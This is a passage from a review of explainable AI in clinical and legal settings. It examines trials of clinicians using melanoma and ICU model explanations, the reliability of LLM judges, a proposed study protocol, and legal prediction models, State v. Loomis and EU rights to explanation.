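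In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and nevi (benign moles) in three phases, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on nevi) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they received the diagnosis. It rose only to 73.2% when they also received the explanation, and this second increase could easily be due to chance.

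With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%, without a measurable gain in accuracy. They agreed with the model in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so it is unclear from this study whether the explanations increased over-reliance.

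The higher trust also did not vary visibly with the model's certainty. In the third phase, the display showed how certain the model was of its diagnosis, yet clinicians' average trust score was 6.95 out of 10 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was unsure. A useful explanation should make readers more cautious about doubtful advice. Because the certainty display was also new in that phase, the explanation alone may not account for the rise in clinicians' confidence.

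In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model's explanations overlapped with clinicians' explanations about as much as clinicians' explanations overlapped with one another, but both overlaps were low. The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of characteristics as twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the lists. It averaged 0.27 between the model and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion. For comparison, two people who each name three characteristics and share one have an overlap of 0.33. Chanda and colleagues describe the model's explanations as strongly aligned with the clinicians' own, but even a good explanation is likely to score low against a single dermatologist's reasons.

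One annotator's habit can shape the explanations every user sees. "Melanoma simulator", an item on the list, means a benign mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images chose it for most of the nevi (moles), and it became the model's most common explanation for a benign diagnosis. Many participants disagreed with it. For melanomas, clinicians' trust was slightly higher when the model's reasons matched their own (a correlation of 0.23), but this was not the case for nevi.

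Familiarity with the vocabulary may matter too. Clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, gained more from the explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy had the largest fall in accuracy when explanations were added. This fits the idea that a term is an expert feature only for readers who use it, though the correlation with experience was weak, at 0.2.

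### A follow-up with a clearer gain

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The gain is equivalent to each dermatologist correctly diagnosing just under half an image more. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

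The new version showed only the explanation with the highest model confidence, while the earlier one listed every characteristic the model detected, including doubtful ones. The model was also more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. Any of these changes could explain the better result.

Every dermatologist saw the images first without explanations and then with them, so the second look at each image could also explain the result. The researchers argue that doctors have poor memory for medical images, but a person can benefit from more time on a case without remembering it. A control group that repeated the task without explanations would have separated the two effects.

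The headline figure is again an average over cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong. In the 753 cases used for the eye-tracking analysis, dermatologists agreed with the model 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them, so part of the gain may come from greater agreement with a fairly accurate model. They made an average of 22.7 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when they disagreed with the model, compared with 16.7 when they agreed. When the model was wrong, explanations made no significant difference to the number of fixations, so these data don't show that explanations helped dermatologists notice errors.

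The first model diagnosed by applying a rule to the characteristics it found. The second model predicts the diagnosis and the characteristics in separate outputs so that it can learn from images without expert labels. As a result, the characteristics on the screen no longer determine the diagnosis. A small gain in accuracy is welcome, but Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed that better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

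The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that only eight of its studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with a model's prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map.

| Participants | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
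| 116 clinicians, skin lesions | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In the two studies with a baseline, the advice added 5 to 6 points and the explanation added less than 1. Explanations came last in all three studies, so practice or a second look would tend to make them seem more helpful, but their benefit was still small.

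### How far clinicians agree about written explanations

The most recent evidence on explanations by language models comes mainly from people rating the explanations, not from trials that measure decisions. It raises the more basic question of whether two clinicians would judge the same explanation the same way.

Yeo and colleagues, whose dictionary of patterns in intensive care records was described earlier, asked four specialists with at least ten years' experience to compare explanations of 50 predictions. For each patient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two explanations of under 150 words. One used five named patterns from the dictionary, such as "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury), and the other used the 75 individual readings with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method. The specialists chose the better explanation or called a tie on three questions: whether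 its reasoning used clinical concepts, whether it would help with next steps, and whether it accurately conveyed the analysis it was based on. GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, answered the same questions.

The third question is narrower than faithfulness as defined here. It is about whether the prose matches the analysis that Claude received, not whether that analysis is true of the prediction model.

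| Question | Specialists' majority (dictionary–attribution, ties) | LLM judge (same order) | Agreement among specialists (Fleiss' kappa) | Average agreement between a specialist and the judge (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39–4 (7) | 33–15 (2) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Next steps | 23–9 (18) | 32–18 (0) | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy to the analysis | 4–4 (42) | 15–11 (24) | −0.06 | 0.08 |

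The specialists and the judge both preferred the dictionary version overall on the first two questions. Yeo and colleagues report that the specialists' and the judge's preferences went in the same direction on all three questions, but the specialists' vote on the third was a tie.

Agreement on individual patients was close to what chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, and zero again means chance. On the first question, the four specialists between them chose the dictionary version 67% of the time, the attribution version 20% and a tie 13%. Two people who picked at random with those frequencies would agree on

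$$0.67^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.51$$

or 51% of patients. A kappa of 0.04 means that the specialists actually agreed on about 53%.

Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ties. One specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie on the third question, while another never used the option. They also report that when two specialists both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same one 68% of the time. Because all four leaned towards the dictionary version, they would have matched about 64% of the time by picking at random with their individual leanings. Ties explain some of the low kappa, but agreement on the first question is still close to chance without them.

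The specialists may have been responding to something simple that most of the dictionary explanations shared, such as a tidy clinical name for each problem. The first question encourages this response, since it favours explanations that identify concepts over those that list abnormal readings. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions from the dictionary's patterns, the LLM judge's preference on this question almost vanished, at 24 to 23. When they let a language model group the attribution method's readings into concepts for each patient, the judge preferred that version to the dictionary by 39 to 11. No specialist repeated these comparisons, so we know only that the names account for most of the judge's preference.

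### Speech-language pathologists

In a smaller study, clinicians rated explanations on a scale instead of choosing between two texts. In Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed transcripts of people describing a well-known test picture of a boy stealing cookies while a sink overflows. The model scored seven aspects of language and thinking from normal to severely impaired, with supporting quotes from the transcript. Eight speech-language pathologists then rated how much they agreed with its explanations for ten speakers.

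The pathologists' agreement averaged 3.99 out of 5. They could see each speaker's diagnosis and score on a standard memory and thinking test, so they already knew roughly what a sensible assessment would conclude. Even so, agreement was lower for the six speakers with probable Alzheimer's disease (3.8) than for the four healthy speakers (4.3), and the Alzheimer's group is where clinicians most need the details to be right.

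The researchers describe the consistency between raters as moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63. This measure is 1 if raters never differ and close to zero if their scores reveal nothing about the speakers. The published averages and spreads suggest that 0.63 describes the average of all eight pathologists. If so, the standard formula for converting it to a single rater gives

$$\frac{0.63}{8 - 7 \times 0.63} \approx 0.18$$

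One pathologist's score for one explanation would then say very little about what her colleagues thought of it.

Their written objections were more useful, as were the experts' comments in the T-FIX interviews. Claude treated casual forms like "hafta" as signs of impairment. It also marked speakers down for not mentioning what the people in the picture were thinking, although the standard instructions only ask speakers to describe what is there. It was sometimes too lenient about cause and sequence. A developer can fix each of these problems by rewriting the prompt, but could not have identified them from an average of 3.99.

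### What this means for an LLM judge

In the intensive care study, GPT-4o, the judge, had low agreement with the four specialists, partly because the specialists hardly agreed with one another. No judge can match four people who give different answers. Compared with how well the specialists agreed among themselves, GPT-4o was not clearly worse than a fifth specialist.

But that is a weak reason to replace the specialists with it. A judge that picked the dictionary version two times out of three without reading the explanations would also have matched the majority's overall preference, with near-zero agreement on individual patients. Matching the direction on two questions is also weak evidence, since coin tosses would match both a quarter of the time.

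An LLM judge can reasonably help compare two methods over many cases, provided clinicians have made the same comparison on a sample and reached the same result. These data don't support using a judge to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough to show a physician. Before relying on a judge for that, a developer should check that clinicians agree with one another well above chance, and then that the judge agrees with them about as well. The specialists' verdicts fail the first check, so passing the second is little evidence that the judge is reliable.

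More precise questions would probably help. Two physicians can look up the answer to "Is the lactate value correct?", but their answers to "Which would be more useful?" depend on what each of them would do next. Researchers should also tell raters when to declare a tie, and report agreement on each question alongside the averages. These ratings can't replace a trial that measures how explanations affect clinicians' decisions, because raters may agree about an explanation that leads them all to the wrong diagnosis.

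### A protocol for a small trial

The following design needs 32 clinicians, 80 past cases and about an hour of each person's time. It uses Kayser and colleagues' layout and adds an arm with faulty explanations.

1. **Choose the main result in advance.** This should be accuracy when the advice is wrong, comparing advice with an explanation to advice alone. Register the plan publicly before collecting data, and decide how large a fall in accuracy would stop the hospital from using the explanation.

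2. **Select the cases.** Use cases whose correct answer comes from something other than the model, such as a biopsy or later test results. Include 24 in which the model's real advice was wrong and 56 in which it was right. Ask a few clinicians who won't take part to check them first. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), a simulation with sepsis patients, pilot doctors matched the intended labels of safe or unsafe advice 93% of the time.

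3. **Fix the explanations.** A language model may write something different each time, so generate each explanation once, save it and show everyone the same text. Have two experts rate how much of each one is factually correct. Their ratings will later show whether convincing explanations of wrong advice did the most damage.

4. **Prepare faulty explanations.** *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) offers a method. The researchers shuffled the pairs of features and contributions at random, and experts confirmed that none of the results happened to be plausible. The clinicians did not know that the explanations were faulty. Get ethical approval for this, use no current patients, and tell participants afterwards.

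5. **Rotate the arms.** Split the cases into four sets of 20, each with six wrong pieces of advice, and divide the clinicians into four groups of eight. Everyone then works in every arm but sees each case only once, which avoids the second-look problem in the melanoma studies. Shuffle the order of the sets for each person.

| Group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No advice | Advice | Explanation | Faulty explanation |
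| B | Advice | Explanation | Faulty explanation | No advice |
| C | Explanation | Faulty explanation | No advice | Advice |
| D | Faulty explanation | No advice | Advice | Explanation |

6. **Run the session.** Begin with a few practice cases that don't count. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), an experiment with intensive care doctors, used four. Record each decision and the time it took, and leave questions about trust and usefulness until the end so that they don't interrupt the task. Don't reveal the correct answers along the way, or clinicians will learn how often this selection of cases makes the model fail.

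7. **Analyse right and wrong advice separately.** Use a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between clinicians and in difficulty between cases. If people follow wrong advice as often with faulty explanations as with real ones, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. Compare both with the no-advice arm to see how many of the mistakes clinicians would have made anyway. Then use the hospital's own value of $p$ to estimate overall accuracy in practice, because the trial contains more errors than a good model would make.

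8. **State what the trial could have missed.** Each arm yields 32 × 6, or 192, answers on wrong advice. If accuracy is around 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two arms is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{192}} \approx 0.10$$

or 10 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, Kayser and colleagues, with about 510 such answers per arm, had a margin of about 6 points, only just enough to detect the differences they found. A trial of this size can catch an explanation that does serious harm, but if it finds no significant difference, the hospital still can't conclude that the explanation is safe. It should then recruit more clinicians or keep recording decisions on wrong advice after the system goes into use.

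## Explaining predictions about legal cases

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers in law built much of the link between a model's inputs and the terms experts use, which developers in medicine usually have to build themselves. The legal researchers did this because they wanted programs that could argue about a case as lawyers do. Their basic unit was the legal factor, a pattern of facts that favours one side.

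A factor is therefore an expert feature that is known to favor one side. If an attribution method showed that an owner's efforts to protect a secret had weakened her claim, a lawyer would know from the sign alone that the model or the explanation needed checking.

### Arguing from factors

Much of this work used American trade secret law, under which an owner can claim that a rival wrongly took confidential information. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, lists what a court should consider, including how widely the information is known to outsiders, what the owner did to guard it, and how easily others could duplicate it.

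*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that argues trade secret disputes by comparing them with earlier cases. In an invented dispute, a paint company keeps a formula in a locked safe, but its sales staff have described it to several customers. A chemist then takes the formula to a rival company. Two earlier cases are relevant to this dispute.

| | Security measures (favours owner) | Signed confidentiality agreement (favours owner) | Told outsiders (favours rival) | Easy to duplicate (favours rival) | Winner |
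|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dispute | Yes | No | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Case A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Owner |
| Case B | No | No | Yes | Yes | Rival |

The argument has three steps:

1. The owner cites case A. That owner had also told outsiders, but had taken security measures and won.
2. The rival distinguishes case A, which means pointing to a difference that could change the result. The employee in case A had signed a confidentiality agreement, and this chemist had not. The rival then cites case B, in which an owner who had told outsiders lost.
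3. The owner distinguishes case B. That owner took no security measures, and the product was easy to duplicate.

The owner can add that case A is the closer precedent because it shares two factors with the new dispute, while case B shares only one of those two. HYPO ranks one case above another when it shares all the factors that the other case shares with the dispute, plus at least one more. If each case shares a factor with the dispute that the other lacks, neither ranks higher, so the method doesn't require a judgment about how many minor similarities equal one major one.

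How much case A helps the owner depends on what the judge in that case decided. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes two views. On the first, the result shows only that all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's:

$$\{\text{security}, \text{agreement}\} \succ \{\text{told outsiders}\}$$

This doesn't settle the new dispute, because there was no agreement. On the second view, what counts is the reason the judge gave, which may involve fewer factors. If the judge wrote that security measures were enough, the ranking becomes

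$$\{\text{security}\} \succ \{\text{told outsiders}\}$$

and the paint company should win, since the rival has no other factor in its favour. An explanation that cites a precedent therefore needs to give the judge's reason as well as the facts the two cases share.

HYPO also recorded how strongly a fact applied, so an owner who had told one customer the secret was in a better position than one who had told a hundred. CATO, which Aleven and Ashley developed to teach law students to argue from cases, recorded only whether the fact applied. This lost some detail, as grouping heart rates into bands does, but made cases easier to describe and compare.

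CATO also arranged its factors in a hierarchy, which helps a student play down a difference. The paint company could reply that a locked safe and a signed agreement are both ways of trying to keep the formula secret. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2011) later wrote arguments of this type as explicit rules, along with the ways an opponent can attack each one.

A list of feature scores would show the paint company's lawyer only which facts counted and by how much. She would still have to find the precedents and prepare for the other side's replies. Her work also involves more than factors and precedents. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) describes several kinds of legal reasoning, including applying rules and appealing to the purpose of a policy.

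The main drawback of these programs is the labour of defining the factors for each area of law, then going through every case to record which ones apply.

### Predicting outcomes from the full text

Models that learn from the text of past cases need only the documents and the outcomes, not a list of factors. But they can learn things that no lawyer would accept as relevant. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict whether the court found a violation of the human rights convention. The input was the facts section of each judgment, from about 11,000 cases.

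One cue was paragraph numbering. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning that the court had rejected them on formal grounds without considering the complaint. The dataset labelled these cases "no violation". In most judgments, a section on procedure comes before the facts, so the facts start at a higher paragraph number. Inadmissible cases have no such section, so a model could predict their label from the low paragraph numbers.

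When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score fell from 81.2 to 51.2. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. A model trained without the paragraph numbers scored 82.7, so they were not necessary for good predictions.

The word "represented" was another cue, because inadmissible cases typically opened with a standard sentence naming the applicant's lawyer. Inserting the word into the facts of a case with a violation could reverse the model's prediction. This tests the model directly, like changing the hospital site in the sepsis example, and is stronger evidence than any highlighted passage.

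Court staff don't finish the section on facts until the judges have decided, so the facts may be worded to fit the result. That would make the outcome easier to predict than in a case that is still open.

Santosh and colleagues suppressed such cues in two steps. First, they trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from individual words, removed the words the trees had used, and repeated the process. An expert on the court then sorted the removed words into legally relevant ones and distractions. This took her much less time than marking up whole cases would have.

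In the second step, they attached small networks that tried to recover each distraction from the main model's internal values. The distractions were the rejected words, the country being sued and the length of the text. The small networks learned to reduce their own errors, while the main model learned to increase those errors and still predict the outcome:

$$\min_{\text{main model}}\; L_{\text{outcome}} - \sum_k \lambda_k L_k$$

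Here $L_{\text{outcome}}$ is the error in predicting the outcome, $L_k$ is the error of the small network in detecting distraction $k$, and $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly to suppress that distraction.

To measure agreement with experts, the researchers scored each paragraph using Integrated Gradients, the attribution method from the intensive care study. If an expert had marked 12 paragraphs as relevant, they took the model's 12 highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the percentage that the expert had also marked.

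| What the model predicts | Random paragraphs | Original model | Paragraph numbers removed | All distractions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Which articles the court found violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| The same, given the articles invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

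The full method gave the best agreement on every task and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. But even the best score, 46.0, is only about 15% of the way from random choice, the proper baseline, to perfect agreement. Each test used 50 marked cases and the standard errors are around 3 points, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

The reference markings don't quite fit the last two tasks either. They came from an earlier project in which an expert marked the paragraphs that supported the applicant's allegations. Santosh and colleagues assumed that the same paragraphs would be relevant to whether the court found a violation, but a government's successful defence could depend on other paragraphs.

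Their approach removes bad cues from the prediction instead of rewarding good ones in the explanation, so it avoids a problem with training a model to match expert criteria. But it can remove only the cues that someone has found, and the researchers suspect that the model partly switched to other cues.

### When lawyers mark different passages

Santosh and colleagues suggested that agreement between experts would be a natural upper limit for a model, but knew of no study that had measured it. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the rationale in 40 cases from the same court. A rationale is the set of passages that a person or model identifies as the reasons for a decision. The lawyers predicted the outcome for each article that an applicant had invoked, which gave 76 case-article pairs, and highlighted the words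 that supported each prediction.

The average Cohen's kappa was 0.24. The best pair reached only 0.56, and three pairs scored below zero, which means they agreed less than expected by chance. The cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked about 485 and the other 373. By a rough calculation, a kappa of 0.24 means that both marked about 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked words at random.

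Some of the disagreement was avoidable. The court's database often listed only the main allegation, and the researchers had to recover the rest from the judgments. Agreement averaged 0.09 for allegations missing from the database and 0.28 for the others. It was also lower for Article 6, on fair trials (0.15), than for other articles (0.26). Article 6 has several parts, and the lawyers' instructions did not specify which part the applicant relied on. More precise instructions might well have raised agreement in both cases.

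Xu and colleagues also give contradictory accounts of when the lawyers' markings agreed more. In one passage, they report the surprising result that agreement was higher when the lawyers predicted different outcomes (0.34 compared with 0.23). This is possible, since two lawyers can use the same fact to argue opposite sides. But their description of the method gives the higher figure for pairs with the same prediction, which is the expected result, so the finding needs checking against the data.

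The models' markings agreed even less with the lawyers' markings. Across six models, the average kappa was about 0.12 with one lawyer and 0.09 with the other. The three models that also received the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better than the other three, but their agreement with the lawyers was hardly any higher.

Xu and colleagues call this agreement, a kappa of 0.12, very low. But a second human rights specialist achieved only about twice that, so the low kappa does not by itself show that the models missed almost all of the right passages.

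A benchmark can still be useful when experts disagree, provided it keeps their markings separate. Merging them into one "correct" answer would hide the disagreement and penalise a model for siding with either lawyer. One option is to require only the passages that both lawyers marked and to accept any passage that at least one of them marked. With $M$ for the model's words and $A$ and $B$ for the lawyers', this gives two scores:

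$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap A \cap B|}{|A \cap B|}, \qquad \text{acceptability} = \frac{|M \cap (A \cup B)|}{|M|}$$

Suppose a model marks 400 words in an average case. If these include 90 of the 150 words that both lawyers marked, coverage is 60%. If 300 of the 400 were marked by at least one lawyer, acceptability is 75%. Scoring a third lawyer's markings in the same way would show what a good result looks like.

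Lawyers who highlight passages for the benchmark should also write a sentence about why each passage matters, because highlighting alone can't show whether two people who chose the same passage had the same reason.

### Bringing factors back

Factors could reduce this problem, because two lawyers may highlight different sentences that show the same factor, such as the owner guarding its secret. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (2024) cites work by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon that combines machine learning with an explicit model of legal knowledge. In such a design, a learned model finds the factors in the text and a separate set of rules derives the outcome from them.

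The rules can be written as an abstract dialectical framework, a network of statements that each have a condition for acceptance. For the paint company, the condition for "the owner tried to keep the formula secret" might be that there were security measures or a confidentiality agreement. The condition for "the formula is a trade secret" might then be that the owner tried to keep it secret and others could not easily duplicate it. A lawyer can follow every step and challenge any rule she thinks is wrong.

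The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, with legal factors as the concepts and written rules as the prediction stage. If the rules receive only a yes or no for each factor, those inputs can carry little hidden information. The rules then explain the second stage accurately by construction, but the lawyer still has to check that the first stage found the right factors. A model that identifies each of five factors correctly 90% of the time gets all five right in only 59% of cases ($0.9^5$), assuming its mistakes are independent. However, the lawyer can see each factor and correct it.

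Writing the list of factors is the other labor-intensive step. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose and define factors from raw court opinions, with little human involvement. These factors predicted outcomes moderately well, though not as well as factors defined by experts.

Predictive success is a useful check, but it can't establish that a proposed factor is legally sound. "The applicant was represented" would also have predicted outcomes well in the European data. Judges also write their opinions after reaching a decision, so a language model could mistake a judge's way of presenting the facts for a factor that existed before the decision. A lawyer should therefore review the list of factors, which is much quicker than writing one, and test it on documents written before the decision.

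Some researchers have used legal reasoning to explain models in other fields. Bench-Capon and Atkinson mention customer churn, poisonous mushrooms and university admissions as examples. An applicant might learn that a university admitted someone with similar grades but more relevant experience. Such comparisons are easy to understand, but a developer still has to test whether they are faithful to the model.

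### Lawyers' ratings of explanations

Santosh and colleagues asked their expert to compare the passages highlighted by two versions of the model in 40 cases. She rated each version's highlights on a scale from −2 to 2, and the order of the versions varied so that it wouldn't reveal which was which. When all the distractions were suppressed, her average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.55 for whether the highlights were enough to reach the prediction, and from 0.48 to 0.63 for avoiding irrelevant words.

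These ratings are consistent with the paragraph scores, but they come from one person, who also helped choose the distractions and co-wrote the paper. The researchers also cite a small earlier study by Branting and colleagues, in which users did not find a model's highlighting useful for making their own predictions.

Written explanations are easier for a lawyer to read than scattered highlights, but they are harder to judge fairly. Three advocates rated Vichara, the system for Indian appeals. A panel that small can catch obvious legal mistakes, but if two specialists can't agree on which facts matter, the average of three ratings may depend heavily on who was on the panel.

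Checking that an explanation cites the right law isn't enough either. Sadhu and colleagues found that a model can name the correct rule and still give the same verdict when the rule changes. A more informative study would ask each lawyer to predict the outcome and record her reasons before seeing the model's. She would then answer specific questions about the model's explanation, such as whether a cited case exists, whether it supports the point and whether the explanation ignores an obvious counterargument. As in the clinician trials, the sample would need to include cases the model predicted wrongly.

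### Predictive features and permitted reasons

A judge can rely only on reasons that the law permits, whereas a physician can use any sign that reliably indicates disease, even if nobody understands why it works. For example, the country being sued helps to predict cases at the European Court of Human Rights, since applicants bring certain complaints mainly against a few governments, but a judge could not find a violation on that basis.

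Whether an explanation should include a feature such as the country depends on the explanation's purpose. A lawyer deciding whether to take a case needs to know if the estimate depends mostly on the country, because the estimate then contains very little information about her client's facts. A judge can't use the country at all to justify a ruling.

| Feature | Could it help a prediction? | Could a judge give it as a reason? |
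|---|---|---|
| The owner's security measures in a trade secret case | Yes | Yes |
| The country being sued | Yes | No |
| The word "represented" in the facts | Yes, because of how the dataset was built | No |

A system that predicts an outcome and then writes a legal argument for it can hide this difference, because the argument may cite only permitted reasons even if the prediction depended on the country. A developer should therefore show what affected the prediction separately from the arguments available to each side.

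Removing a forbidden feature from the explanation doesn't stop the model from using it. If the tool is meant for a court, the developer has to change the model and then test whether other features act as substitutes for it.

### State v. Loomis

American courts faced a version of this problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores on a scale from 1 to 10, and all three were high. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation.

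The company treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not see how it had weighted his answers. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the argument. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. The court found it sufficient that he could check these answers and dispute the resulting scores.

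The decision places limits on the judge instead of requiring an explanation from the company. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether he can safely stay in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores has to warn the court that:

- the company has not disclosed how it weights the factors;
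- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the tool was designed for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A list of feature scores would not satisfy these requirements, because it contains neither the warnings nor the judge's own reasons. It would still have helped Loomis, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. Running the model again with the gender changed would have shown how much gender mattered, but not whether using it was lawful.

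The court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in choosing the sentence. A risk score can therefore be allowed to use a feature that a judge could not give as a reason for a sentence.

The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court relied on this statement. A developer can test such a statement about a model by removing the score and repeating the decision, but nobody can do this with a judge, which is one reason courts put so much weight on written reasons. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote separately that a judge who considers a tool like COMPAS must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

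### A right to the procedure actually applied

European law gives people a more direct claim to an explanation when a decision is fully automated. In Austria, a phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the assessment.

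In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on what the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person to know about how a firm used their data. The firm must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. The word "actually" makes this close to a requirement of faithfulness, because a clear and convincing account of some other calculation would not be enough.

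The explanation has to show the person affected which of her data the system used, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

A list of feature scores partly explains a result to an applicant, since it names the data used and shows how much each item contributed. But it can mislead her about what would have changed the result. In a hypothetical example, an applicant needs 60 points, and the system compares her with a reference applicant.

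| Address | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 70 |
| Hers | Reference | 55 |
| Reference | Hers | 58 |
| Hers | Hers | 55 |

The Shapley values are −9 for her address and −6 for her income. A better address alone would have raised her score to 58, and a better income alone would have left it at 55, neither of which is enough for approval. The Shapley values are correct, but they don't measure the effect of changing one feature alone. She might wrongly conclude from them that a better address would have added 9 points and taken her to 64, which would have been enough. It would be shorter and more informative to tell her that both changes together would have led to approval, but neither would have alone.

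A company can't avoid this by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the protected information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

CK's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions in which a person uses the output of certain high-risk systems. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

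A list of feature scores would not meet this requirement either. It describes the system's output, but not whether an official followed that output automatically, treated it as one consideration among several or overruled it. The scores could help explain the main elements of the decision if the person receiving the explanation understood the features.

The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 applies only to systems in that high-risk category, so someone turned down for a job today may be unable to use it yet. Her lawyer should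 check the exceptions in Article 113, which sets the dates, before relying on the general date.
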